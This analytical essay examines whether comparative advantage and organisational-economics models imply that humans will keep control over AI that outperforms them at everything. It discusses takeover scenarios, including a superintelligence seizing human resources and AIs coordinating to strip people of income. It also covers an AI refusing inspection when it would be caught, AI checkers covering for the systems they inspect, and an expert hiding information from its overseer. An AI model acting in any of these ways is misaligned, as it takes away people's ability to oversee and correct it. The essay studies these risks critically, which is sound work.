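# Comparative advantage and human control of AI that outperforms people at everything

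## What is comparative advantage, and how is it used to argue that humans will control AI?

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that explains why two parties can both gain from dividing work between them even when one is better at all of it. Economists developed it in the early nineteenth century to analyse trade between countries. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to a future in which AI outperforms people at every task, mostly to argue that people would still find paid work. A related argument is that people will keep directing and correcting AI systems that surpass them, because humans will retain either a comparative advantage or a special standing in checking results, setting goals and making binding decisions.

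### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The standard example comes from David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo supposed that England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the same amount of cloth and 80 for the same amount of wine. Textbooks usually count hours of labour instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

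| | Hours for one unit of cloth | Hours for one unit of wine | Wine given up for one unit of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 100/120 = 5/6 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 90/80 = 9/8 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can produce more of either with the same resources. England still has something to offer because of the opportunity costs in the last column. Opportunity cost is what a party gives up to produce one more unit of something. To make one more unit of cloth, England gives up five-sixths of a unit of wine, while Portugal gives up nine-eighths. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning the lower opportunity cost, even though Portugal is better at making it. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine.

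Suppose each country wants one unit of each good. Without trade, England spends 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England spends 200 hours and Portugal 160, a saving of 20 hours for England and 10 for Portugal. Both countries also save time at other exchange rates, as long as a unit of cloth trades for more than 5/6 and less than 9/8 of a unit of wine.

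Ricardo made the same point about two people in a footnote, which is the closest precedent for the argument about AI. Two men can both make shoes and hats, but one is a fifth better at making hats and a third better at making shoes. Both gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. The modern version replaces the better man with an AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a tool that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate how this works with AIs that are substantially better than human workers at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, thinks it possible for this reason that most people would keep well-paid jobs.

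Ricardo's result shows that the weaker party has a comparative advantage in some task, unless the cost ratios are equal, but it doesn't show which task. It also depends on resources staying where they are, which is partly why England keeps its place in the trade with Portugal. If capital and labour could move freely, Ricardo wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off with the wine and the cloth both made in Portugal.

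### Oversight, control and authority

Trade theory explains who produces what, so an argument about who is in charge also needs a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even long discussions of loss of control often never define the term. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, people could stay in control of their food supply without directing any AI. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control more narrowly as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. The argument from comparative advantage needs a definition close to this narrower one, in which control is the effective power to decide what an AI does and to stop it.

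Oversight means checking what an AI does and correcting it. A person can oversee an AI without controlling it, for instance as an inspector whose findings nobody has to act on. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The clearest case is rubber-stamping, which means approving what a system proposes without a check that could change the outcome. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that this is not meaningful oversight, and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

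*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss has probability E of learning what the available projects are worth, and a subordinate has probability e. The boss picks the project she prefers if she knows their values, and otherwise accepts an informed subordinate's proposal because she might pick something worse herself. So the subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − E)e, even though the boss could overrule him. How much she loses from this depends on how closely his preferences match hers.

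The model applies fairly well to AI. A person who formally commands an AI but cannot follow its work has an E close to zero. That person keeps the right to say no, but the AI has nearly all the influence over what happens.

### The assumption that AI is better at everything

Much of the evidence that people make useful overseers comes from AI that outperforms them on average but not in every case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and tested it against people recruited online, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly and the average person 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and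 leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This is complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. But it came from an absolute human advantage in one part of the work. The researchers found 280 sentences on which people did better than the AI, and gave those sentences to people.

The argument about comparative advantage is meant to hold even for an AI that outperforms people at every task, including judging and checking. This section calls such an AI a "superior AI". Nobody can defend human oversight of a superior AI by pointing to errors that people catch and the AI misses, since a second AI would catch more of them.

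### Three versions of the argument

Only the checking version uses comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense. Its first premise is that work goes best when each party does the tasks in which it has the lower opportunity cost. Its other premises are that people are less far behind AI in checking work than in producing it, and that the AI's capacity is scarce, so an hour it spends checking is an hour it can't spend on other valuable work. The conclusion is that a superior AI should produce and people should check, and that people will keep control by checking.

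Some invented numbers make the middle premise precise. Say a person needs 100 hours to write a program and 10 to check one, and an AI needs one hour to write it and half an hour to check it. The AI is twenty times faster at checking. Yet a check costs the person a tenth of a program and costs the AI half a program, so the comparative advantage in checking is the person's. In general it belongs to the person when

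(human hours to check ÷ human hours to produce) < (AI hours to check ÷ AI hours to produce).

If the person instead needs 80 hours for the check, the left side rises to 0.8 while the right side stays at 0.5, and the person's comparative advantage moves to writing programs. Ricardo's theory allows this. Whether people have a comparative advantage in oversight depends on the actual values of the two ratios, so the answer could differ for accounting, surgery and the design of new AI systems. The comparison also treats human and AI checks as equivalent, which is wrong if the person misses more errors.

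A 2026 Econlib essay makes an argument close to this version, but about jobs. A master weaver who can do everything faster than the apprentice still leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins, because the master's hours are worth more at the loom. The essay argues that AI is in the master's position. Computing power spent on a radiologist's contextual judgement could have been used to read thousands of other scans, so people continue to make those judgements. This reasoning depends on computing power being scarce, and the essay concedes that if computing becomes cheap enough, human wages will fall too.

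The value-grounding version of the argument rests on two premises instead of a comparison of costs: what an AI does is good only if it serves what people want, and people determine what they want, whatever the AI's abilities. It concludes that even a superior AI needs human input, and that people will therefore continue to help steer it. Sophie Bridgers gives the clearest statement of this view, replying to a critic on behalf of the team behind a forum post on *Human-AI Complementarity*. She grants that people are often inaccurate about their own values, but argues that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values": if no human would endorse an action even under the best conditions for reflection, the action is not in line with human values. That seems right as far as it goes, but people can be the source of information without being in charge, as patients are when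 they describe their pain to a doctor.

The legitimacy version holds that only humans, or institutions made up of humans, have the right to make decisions that bind other people. People must therefore keep authority over those decisions even where an AI would decide better. *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, distinguishes decisions of fact from decisions of judgement. According to the essay, if an AI is better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, one should use the AI, but justice is different because what is right is a human question in a way that a diagnosis is not. The argument concludes that people ought to make such decisions, and predicting that they will requires the further premise that societies will respect this rule.

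The value-grounding and legitimacy arguments could both hold even if the checking version fails, because they rest on something that AI is supposed to lack altogether. For the same reason, Ricardo's theorem does not support them.

### Who expects humans to stay in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of future human work as the control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predict that a growing share of jobs and tasks will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Specifying what is wanted is already a surprisingly large part of the effort in any project given to an outside contractor. They cite industrialisation as a precedent. Most work was once manual labour, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines,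 programming robots and responding to breakdowns.

Narayanan and Kapoor envision people controlling AI through audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and strict limits on what it can access. They do not mean having a person approve each action, which they say either decays into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect market forces to be the main reason people keep these roles, with regulation in support, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business.

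Their claim is weaker than one about superior AI, because they do not believe in superior AI. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they dispute that capable systems must acquire power and that AI can far outperform people at many real tasks. In 2025, for instance, they expected AI to gain no meaningful lead over trained people in forecasting elections. They concede that in chess, the human in a human-AI team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Their prediction does not cover a world in which every task becomes like chess.

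Narayanan took the idea further on July 9, 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes taking responsibility for the result. AI shortens the writing, which was perhaps a third of the job to begin with. The engineer becomes something like a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. He sees effort in many fields moving from building to evaluating. He thinks evaluation will be hard to automate because AI does best where results are easy to verify, and judgements about what is desirable are hard to verify.

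In the keynote, Narayanan also frames the forecast as a contest between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win, but only with policy and politics. He adds that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals people intended. He also accepts that staying in control may become impossible in some distant future.

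The crane analogy fits AI with known weaknesses. Narayanan's own team found that the reliability of AI agents improved by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years in which their accuracy rose sharply, and an unreliable machine needs an operator. A superior AI would be like a crane that also judges better than its operator where the load should go, and the analogy gives no reason to keep that operator. Human checking might then be a bottleneck instead of a safeguard. In a model by the economist Christian Catalini, described by MIT Sloan, the cost of automation falls sharply while biology and time limit human verification, so AI agents carry out tasks faster than people can audit them.

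The AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery makes a similar prediction to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In a short note on the Alignment Forum, Panickssery argues that people who predict sweeping automation underestimate how useful human experts will remain for oversight, auditing, accountability and high-level strategy. Panickssery expects people to realise that keeping humans in the loop is critical for making AI safe and robust, which will create demand for experts who can supervise AIs. A commenter objects that oversight and auditing are jobs like any others, so AI might be better at them from the start, with no period in which humans do the new work while AI catches up. Panickssery's note does not answer this objection, because it does not specify whether the experts would be better than AI at auditing or just at less of a disadvantage in auditing than in everything else.

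Every version of the argument that predicts a lasting human role faces two objections. The first compares people to working horses, which engines displaced regardless of any comparative advantage the horses retained. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that, similarly, the resources that keep a human alive and productive might yield more if they went into additional AI. The second objection is that human supervision takes time and introduces errors, which can outweigh its benefits when the AI is superior.

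## Does comparative advantage apply to oversight and authority?

Under certain conditions, Ricardo's theorem implies that the weaker party has a comparative advantage in some task. To derive human control of a superior AI from this, one has to show that the task is checking the AI's work, that checking meets those conditions, and that whoever does the checking ends up in charge.

### Drafting and checking

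Suppose a person can either write 10 drafts or check 10 drafts in an hour, so each check means writing one fewer draft. The person works with one of two AIs, each at least a hundred times faster than the person at both tasks.

| | Drafts per hour | Checks per hour | Drafts the AI gives up for one check | Task for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is faster at checking | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | Drafting |
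| AI that is faster at drafting | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Checking |

The person has the same abilities in both rows, and only the AI's ratio of drafts to checks differs. A new model that improved more at checking than at drafting could therefore move the person from checking to drafting, even though they had become no worse at checking.

How much each side checks matters too. Suppose a draft is useful only after someone has checked it. Either AI can then produce about 909 checked drafts an hour alone, or about 918 with the person's help. In the first row, the person writes 10 drafts and the AI checks all 918, including the person's, so the efficient arrangement makes the AI the supervisor. In the second row, the person checks 10 drafts and the AI checks the other 908. So even where people have the comparative advantage in checking, one person checks about 1% of the work. Having people check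 everything while the AI only drafts would take 1,000 people per AI.

Séb Krier's tool for illustrating comparative advantage gives people work that has little to do with supervision. A commenter on *On comparative advantage and AGI* complains that the tool has humans doing arts and crafts while the AIs do AI research. The post defends the theorem but limits it to identifying who should do which task to get the most output. The theorem does not determine what anyone gets paid or, arguably, who gives the orders.

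### Quality, scarcity and the cost of trading

Ricardo could add up bolts of cloth regardless of who wove them, but it is harder to add up oversight checks regardless of who made them. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, objects that he would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon did better work, even if the human's opportunity cost were low. The same objection applies to the radiologist in the Econlib essay, whose judgement frees computing power to read other scans. Relying on the radiologist is worthwhile only if the radiologist's judgement is nearly as good as the AI's would have been.

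Adding more human checkers can make up for each one being worse than an AI if they miss errors independently of one another. If each person has a 30% chance of noticing a given error, ten people working separately will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But adding people doesn't help with errors that nobody in the group can understand, such as a gap in a proof when none of them knows the mathematics. Suppose 40% of the errors in a superior AI's work are like that. Ten people would then find 58% of all the errors and ten thousand people would find 60%, while one good AI checker might find 90%. Deciding by majority vote can also make a group less accurate than its members. If 101 people each have an independent 40% chance of judging a hard question correctly, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

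A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists equivalent products and perfect information among the theorem's conditions. Buyers with perfect information know exactly what they are getting, so they don't need an inspector. People want to oversee AI because they can't tell how good or safe its work is, and a model that assumes perfect information leaves that problem out.

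The theorem also requires that AI time be scarce. The human's help is valuable because the second AI in the table gives up ten drafts for every check it makes. If its owner could run another copy at no cost, the original could keep drafting while the copy checked, and no drafts would be lost. Copying doesn't change the ratios in the table, so the person keeps the comparative advantage in checking, but it limits how much that advantage is worth. In the example, a person adds as much output as one hundredth of another AI. If that hundredth of an AI costs less than the person, there is no economic reason to use the person.

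Defenders reply that copies run on chips, which are limited. Noah Smith's case for human jobs relies on a constraint of this kind, though in a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* he stresses that he called such jobs possible, not certain. A commenter on the LessWrong post extends the reply, arguing that the relevant constraint is the value of everything else the AI could be doing, which may include things people can't yet conceive of.

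For now, computing power is scarce. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, estimates that each year AI companies triple their computing power, while Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold. Spot prices for computing had risen by more than 40% since February. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming*, also expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models. Patel's post calculates that if one Nvidia H100 chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price.

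Even at that price, which is about $28.50 an hour if the chip runs around the clock, a slow human checker would save little money. If the AI on that chip needs one minute for a check that takes a person an hour, the person's hour of work replaces about 48 cents' worth of computing. According to the post, computing should also eventually become cheap again, once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. So the scarcity condition holds today, but the human role it supports could already be small and would shrink as chips became cheaper.

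Ricardo's example of countries trading cloth for wine also leaves out the cost of shipping. An AI that uses human checkers has to send them the work, explain it, wait, and deal with their mistakes. One critic on LessWrong compares this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The offer may not be worth taking at any price, because the help has negative value. A defender correctly answers that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't cover help with negative value. Anyone applying the theory to oversight therefore has to show first that human help has positive value.

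In the drafting example, a person's hour of checking saves the AI 1% of an hour, or 36 seconds. If the AI spends longer than that preparing the ten drafts for the person and reading the comments, it would get more done by checking them itself. Oversight also tends to take up the AI's time, because the overseer needs evidence about how the AI reached its result. The more the AI's ability exceeds the overseer's, the more it has to explain, and the overseer can't just trust the explanation. Whether supervision is worth that time depends on how much harm it prevents, which output per hour does not measure.

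### The option of being left alone

Both parties in Ricardo's example can refuse to trade. The best-known dispute over whether people and a superior AI could both refuse began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Yudkowsky was replying to people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources.

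Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for Earth, it would have to give up about 0.000000045% of its energy. That is the same share as $77 out of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault owned, and Arnault does not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky compares offering to trade for the sunlight to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault would pay that only if he expected more than $77 of enjoyment from the cookie and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

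Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic and works through an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But he argues that the calculation assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". It takes the weaker country's workers and land as given and covers only how best to use the workers' hours. The stronger country saves one hour by trading. If it could save two by seizing the weaker country's farmland, it would be better off doing that, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky's examples are the land of Native Americans and the horses that people sent to glue factories after cars arrived.

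*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees that the theorem would not protect people from a superintelligence, but gives a different reason. Ricardo's countries gain from trade compared with what they would have on their own. That comparison makes sense only if each country can choose not to trade, which requires that it own itself. Horses never had that choice, so on this view the theorem did not apply to them, and their fate doesn't show that it is wrong.

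The post illustrates the point with an evil double of Ricardo in a mirror universe. In his model, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and forces everyone there to produce whatever he likes. He should still assign cloth and wine according to opportunity cost, because that gets him the most of both. But whether the Portuguese benefit depends on his preferences, because their alternative is death rather than the self-sufficiency they could fall back on in the original model. The post's author reread it a year later and still endorsed it, adding that a superintelligence would probably not meet the theorem's conditions, because an agent that can take what it wants doesn't have to trade for it.

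This version is more useful than Yudkowsky's for thinking about control because it separates two results that usually come together: a certain division of work produces the most, and both sides benefit from it. Only the first still holds after the conquest. The argument that people will keep control by checking AI's work relies on that first result, which is compatible with any distribution of power. If the Portuguese had a comparative advantage in inspecting cloth, the dictator would make them inspect it, but this would not give them control of England. A superior AI could likewise have people check its drafts without giving them control over it.

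The freedom to refuse also causes trouble when the AI has it. If human inspection is a service that an AI may decline, the AI can decline it in exactly the cases where an inspector would have stopped it. If the AI may not decline, people already control it through whatever prevents the refusal, perhaps their ability to cut off its power. Comparative advantage might help them decide which checks to do themselves, but it would not be the source of their control.

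### What the defenders of trade reply

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defends trade between people and AIs at length, pointing out that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires because they have more to sell than a cookie. Countries trade despite huge differences in military power, which social scientists usually explain by the fact that war generally costs more than a compromise. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but the occupation would cost more than it was worth. By the same reasoning, showing that a superior AI could easily dispose of people isn't enough, because the gain has to exceed the cost. The gain may be tiny when other raw materials are abundant, and the cost includes human resistance and the distrust of other AIs that might fear the same treatment.

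The same commenter thinks it matters that AIs will arrive in a world that already has law and property. Unlike horses, they can talk to people and sign contracts. A purely selfish person might still obey the law, because otherwise nobody would do business with him and he might go to prison. An AI with no concern for people could have similar reasons to get rich within the system instead of overthrowing it.

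Other commenters doubt that these reasons would last. One expects advanced nanotechnology to make killing everyone almost effortless. Another argues that legal rights depend on a fragile balance of power, which a superintelligence would upset, and asks who would enforce the contracts. The defender replies that society will probably foresee such technologies and develop defences along the way.

The Costa Rica argument is a good answer to anyone who infers an attack from a difference in power alone. The rest of the dispute depends on how much an AI would lose and gain by removing people, and nobody in the exchange has a reliable estimate of either. Knowing both would help settle whether people survive more than whether they stay in control. The United States leaves Costa Rica in peace without being supervised by it. The defender of trade says explicitly that humans may not own all the wealth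 or control everything forever. Another commenter describes a possible peace without control, in which AIs respect property rights and leave individuals a great deal of personal freedom, but human choices no longer affect the course of civilisation.

### A right to decide is not a product

Two countries that specialise and trade can both end up with more cloth and wine, because specialisation lets the same hours of labour produce more. Dividing labour between people and an AI cannot give both more of the final say over a particular matter. If the AI gains the final say on whether to shut down a power station, people lose it.

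Comparative advantage applies to the work of making a decision, such as reading the evidence, comparing the options and writing down the reasons, because that work takes time that has other uses. It doesn't determine who has the authority to decide. If a judge has a clerk who reads faster and writes better opinions, they can use opportunity costs to choose which of them should summarise the evidence. But the judge's right to rule comes from the law, and the judge would keep it even if the clerk had the lower opportunity cost in every part of the job.

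The example partly supports human authority, because if the right to decide never depended on being the more efficient decider, an AI's efficiency does not by itself take that right away. But a judge who hands over all the reading and thinking, and signs whatever comes back, has only formal authority left. Following comparative advantage can lead to this, since the efficient arrangement in the first row of the table gives every check to the AI. The judge keeps real authority by being willing to spend time on cases the clerk could handle better, which departs from the efficient division of work.

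Oversight also lacks a willing trading partner. Portugal makes wine for England because the Portuguese want English cloth. An AI under inspection has not requested the inspection, just as a taxpayer has not requested an audit. The auditor works for the state, and the taxpayer may be better off with a lazy auditor or none at all. Describing this relationship as an exchange of drafts for checks leaves out the conflict of interest that makes the audit necessary.

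### People as the buyers of oversight

The best reply is that this argument misidentifies the buyer. The buyers are the people and companies that own the AIs and want assurance about what the AIs do. The sellers are human checkers and other AIs that act as checkers, so the relevant comparison is between those two, and the AI under inspection doesn't need to agree to anything.

This restores much of the argument. Owners can refuse to buy, and human checkers can refuse to work. Opportunity cost also applies again. An owner whose AI is faster at drafting gives up ten drafts each time that AI makes a check. If the owner can hire a person to make an equally good check for less than those ten drafts are worth, the person should get the job.

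However, the argument depends heavily on the checks being "equally good". For routine drafts, an owner might accept a somewhat worse check at a lower price. Someone who wants assurance that an AI will not cause a disaster has less reason to save money, and a superior AI is by assumption the better checker. The owner might still prefer people because an AI checker could share the faults of the AI it inspects, or could cover for it. That is a serious reason, but it concerns whom the owner can trust, and it would be just as strong if computing were free and people had no comparative advantage in checking.

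If the owners hire AI checkers for everything, the buyers' reply is that they are still in charge, just as a factory owner is in charge without inspecting the goods. But then their control comes from owning the AIs and being able to enforce that ownership, regardless of who has the comparative advantage in checking. The reply explains how people who already have control might spend their money on oversight, so it can't also explain why they have control.

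One of Yudkowsky's commenters describes how that ownership might end. If AIs get rich peacefully and come to produce everything, people will live on income from capital or taxes while contributing nothing. The AIs would then be better off under a system that gave people no income, and would only have to coordinate on switching to it, which the commenter expects superintelligences to find fairly easy. Pensioners and shareholders can draw an income for decades without working for it, so producing nothing doesn't always mean losing one's property. But humans staff the courts and police forces that protect them, and most of those humans expect to be pensioners themselves.

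## Can the less capable party supervise the more capable one?

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) presents a standard economic model of how people of unequal ability should work together in a firm. Because it is difficult to match each problem with someone who knows how to solve it, a firm does well to have most of its staff learn to handle the common problems and a few specialists above them deal with the rest. Under comparative advantage, the most capable people become the specialists. Having people supervise a superior AI that does the work would reverse this arrangement.

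### Why the best problem solvers end up at the top

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. Every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A worker with knowledge 0.6 solves the 60% of problems with difficulty up to 0.6 and can pass the rest to a solver. Each request uses some of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

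Suppose a solver takes half as long to handle a request as to attempt a new problem. Five workers with knowledge 0.6 fail on two problems out of five, which is just enough to keep one solver busy. If the solver has knowledge 0.9, she solves three-quarters of the problems they fail on, those with difficulties between 0.6 and 0.9. Together the six people solve 4.5 problems in the time they would take to solve 3.9 separately. If she swaps places with one of the workers, output falls to 3.3, because the new solver can't solve any problem that the others fail on.

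In the earlier example of drafting and checking, either side could have the comparative advantage in checking, but here the less knowledgeable person never has the comparative advantage in solving, because his help is worth nothing to anyone who knows as much as he does. To illustrate the result, Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, saying in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions.

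In the model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. Each agent can work alone, serve as a worker, or serve as a solver. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, and they prove that human solvers then know at least as much as the AI, while human workers know no more than it does. A person with knowledge 0.9 can solve 80% of the problems that an AI with knowledge 0.5 cannot. That share falls to half if the AI's knowledge is 0.8, and to zero once it reaches 0.9.

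Whether people move into problem solving or out of it depends on how capable the AI is. If it knows only as much as the people who did routine work before, some of them move up into problem solving. This resembles Narayanan's forecast that human effort will shift from building to evaluating, and Ide and Talamàs mention a 2022 survey in which junior lawyers moved to more complex work after AI took over document review. If the AI knows as much as the former problem solvers, people move from problem solving into routine work. A shift towards supervision in the early years of AI is therefore poor evidence that the shift will last.

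Requiring a person in every task does not reverse the hierarchy either. Ide and Talamàs also study non-autonomous AI, which for technical or legal reasons can advise but can't carry out work alone. People are indispensable in this economy, but the least knowledgeable of them do the work and take their hard problems to the AI, which acts as the solver. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power goes unused.

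The model leaves out much of what makes oversight difficult. In it, everyone can see how much everyone else knows, and a worker who fails always recognises the failure. Real overseers also have to find errors that the AI has missed or concealed. This makes the job harder for a less knowledgeable person, unless finding an error takes less knowledge than solving the problem.

### Uneven abilities

People who are worse than an AI overall can still be better at part of the work. Ide and Talamàs (2024) allow for this in *The Turing Valley* by giving knowledge more than one dimension. Solving a legal problem, for example, might require both enough technical knowledge and enough understanding of the client, so a party who is excellent at one can still fail because of the other.

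Suppose the two difficulties are independent and all values are equally likely. A person scores 0.4 on the technical dimension and 0.9 on the client dimension, while an AI scores 0.9 and 0.5. The person solves 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of problems and the AI solves 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Both can solve 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which leaves 16% that only the person can solve. The AI passes the person the 55% of problems it can't solve, and the person solves 29% of those (16/55). The table shows how that share changes as the AI improves.

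| AI's technical and client scores | Solved by the AI | Solved only by the person | Share of the AI's failures that the person solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 45% | 16% | 29% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 32% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 63% | 8% | 22% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The person becomes more useful as the AI improves where it is already strong, because more of the remaining problems need the person's strength, but less useful as the AI improves where it is weak. By the last row, the AI equals the person in one dimension and far exceeds them in the other, so it has no failures left that the person could fix.

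Even in the first row, supervising the AI may not be a good use of the person's time. The AI has already solved many of the problems that the person finds easy, so the person solves only 29% of the problems the AI fails to solve, compared with 36% of new problems. If a referral takes as long as a new problem, the person would solve more by working alone. The hierarchy becomes much more attractive if the two can combine their strengths on a single problem. With the AI's technical knowledge and the person's understanding of the client, they could solve 81% of all problems, including 65% of those that the AI fails to solve alone.

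*The Turing Valley* reports a similar pattern for wages. Total labour income falls when AI improves in dimensions where it is worse than people and rises when it improves in dimensions where it is better. An AI that starts out behind in everything and improves gradually therefore first lowers labour income and then raises it. Labour income can recover without people supervising anything. In Ide and Talamàs's one-dimensional model, the least knowledgeable people can earn more once AI is good enough to help them with hard problems, so wages can rise while people work at the bottom of the hierarchy.

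In the table, progress on the AI's weak side always makes the person less useful, but that depends on the two difficulties being independent. Suppose they are related: both parties can solve 10% of problems, only the AI can solve 30%, only the person can solve 20%, and neither can solve 40%. The AI fails on 60% of problems, and the person can solve a third of those.

Suppose the AI then improves on its weak side and solves another 12 of every 100 problems, 10 that neither party could solve before and two that the person could. It now fails on 48, of which the person can solve 18. The person can therefore solve 37.5% of the AI's failures, up from 33%, because the person was wasting time on most of the problems that the AI has newly solved.

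So an improvement in an AI's weakest skill doesn't always make human supervisors less useful. But once the AI has caught up with the person in that skill, no problems remain that only the person can solve, whatever the pattern of difficulties. The example supports human help for an AI that is still worse than people at some things, but not for one that is better at everything.

### A boss who knows less

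The person in charge doesn't have to be the best problem solver. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, the boss can overrule a subordinate who is far better informed. Suppose she knows the value of the available projects in 5% of cases and he knows it in 99%. She chooses in the 5% of cases where she is informed. In about 94% of cases (0.95 × 0.99), only he is informed, and she accepts his proposal. In the remaining 1%, neither knows enough, and they do nothing.

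To see how much a mismatch of interests costs her, let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and let his favourite give her a fraction α of that on average. Her expected benefit before the cost of informing herself is

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where E and e are their chances of being informed. With the figures above, she gets about 90% of B if α is 0.9 and about 24% if α is 0.2. She has the same formal authority in both cases, and he settles the same share of decisions.

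The model assumes that α is above zero, which means that the expert's favourite project is better for the boss than no project. It therefore makes sense for her to approve proposals she doesn't understand. Someone worried about a superior AI would dispute this assumption. If some proposals would do serious harm, the boss may be better off refusing everything, but then she loses the benefit of having an expert.

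Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course in a footnote. An uninformed boss can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate has shown that it is not the harmful one. Her veto then forces him to reveal something she couldn't have found out herself. But this works only if he can give her evidence she can verify. A persuasive explanation is not enough, because he could give one for the harmful project too.

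The subordinate may also prefer to keep the boss ignorant. In the model, he can give her information that makes it easier for her to investigate. This makes her more likely to choose for herself, so he benefits only if her favourite project would give him a fraction of his best outcome greater than e, his own chance of being informed. A subordinate who is informed half the time will share if her favourite gives him more than half of his best outcome, while one who is informed 99% of the time will share only if it gives him more than 99%. Greater ability therefore makes a subordinate less willing to help the boss check his work, even if his aims have not changed. An AI would have this reason to withhold information only if it cared which project went ahead.

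There is also an argument for giving people authority even when they are less accurate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an owner who must choose whether an employee or an AI makes the final decision. The AI costs nothing to run and recommends what is best for the owner whenever it finds the answer. The employee must make an effort to learn anything and has his own preferences. If the AI decides, he is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" because his work seldom changes the result.

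Giving the employee authority can help the owner, as an example shows. Suppose the AI finds the answer 60% of the time, the employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the owner as her own favourite, and the owner's favourite gives him half of what he wants. With a simple quadratic disutility of effort, the employee learns the answer 40% of the time if the AI has authority and 70% of the time if he does. The owner gets 74% of the best possible result when the AI has authority and 81% when the employee does. Although his motives are worse than the AI's, she gains by letting him decide because he then works harder to find the answer.

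If the AI instead finds the answer 95% of the time, the owner does better by giving it authority. She then gets 95% of her best result, compared with 92% if the employee has authority. Athey and colleagues find that the AI should always have authority if its success rate is at least the share of her best result that the owner gets from the employee's favourite option. An owner with a perfect AI would therefore use it and give it authority.

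The effort argument is useful for designing oversight of imperfect AI. An overseer who never decides anything has little reason to stay alert, and Athey and colleagues show that an owner may want a less reliable AI to keep people working. But the argument assumes that an owner has authority over both the employee and the AI, and that the AI shares her aims, so it can't explain how she would keep control of an AI that didn't.

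### Owners, boards and ministers

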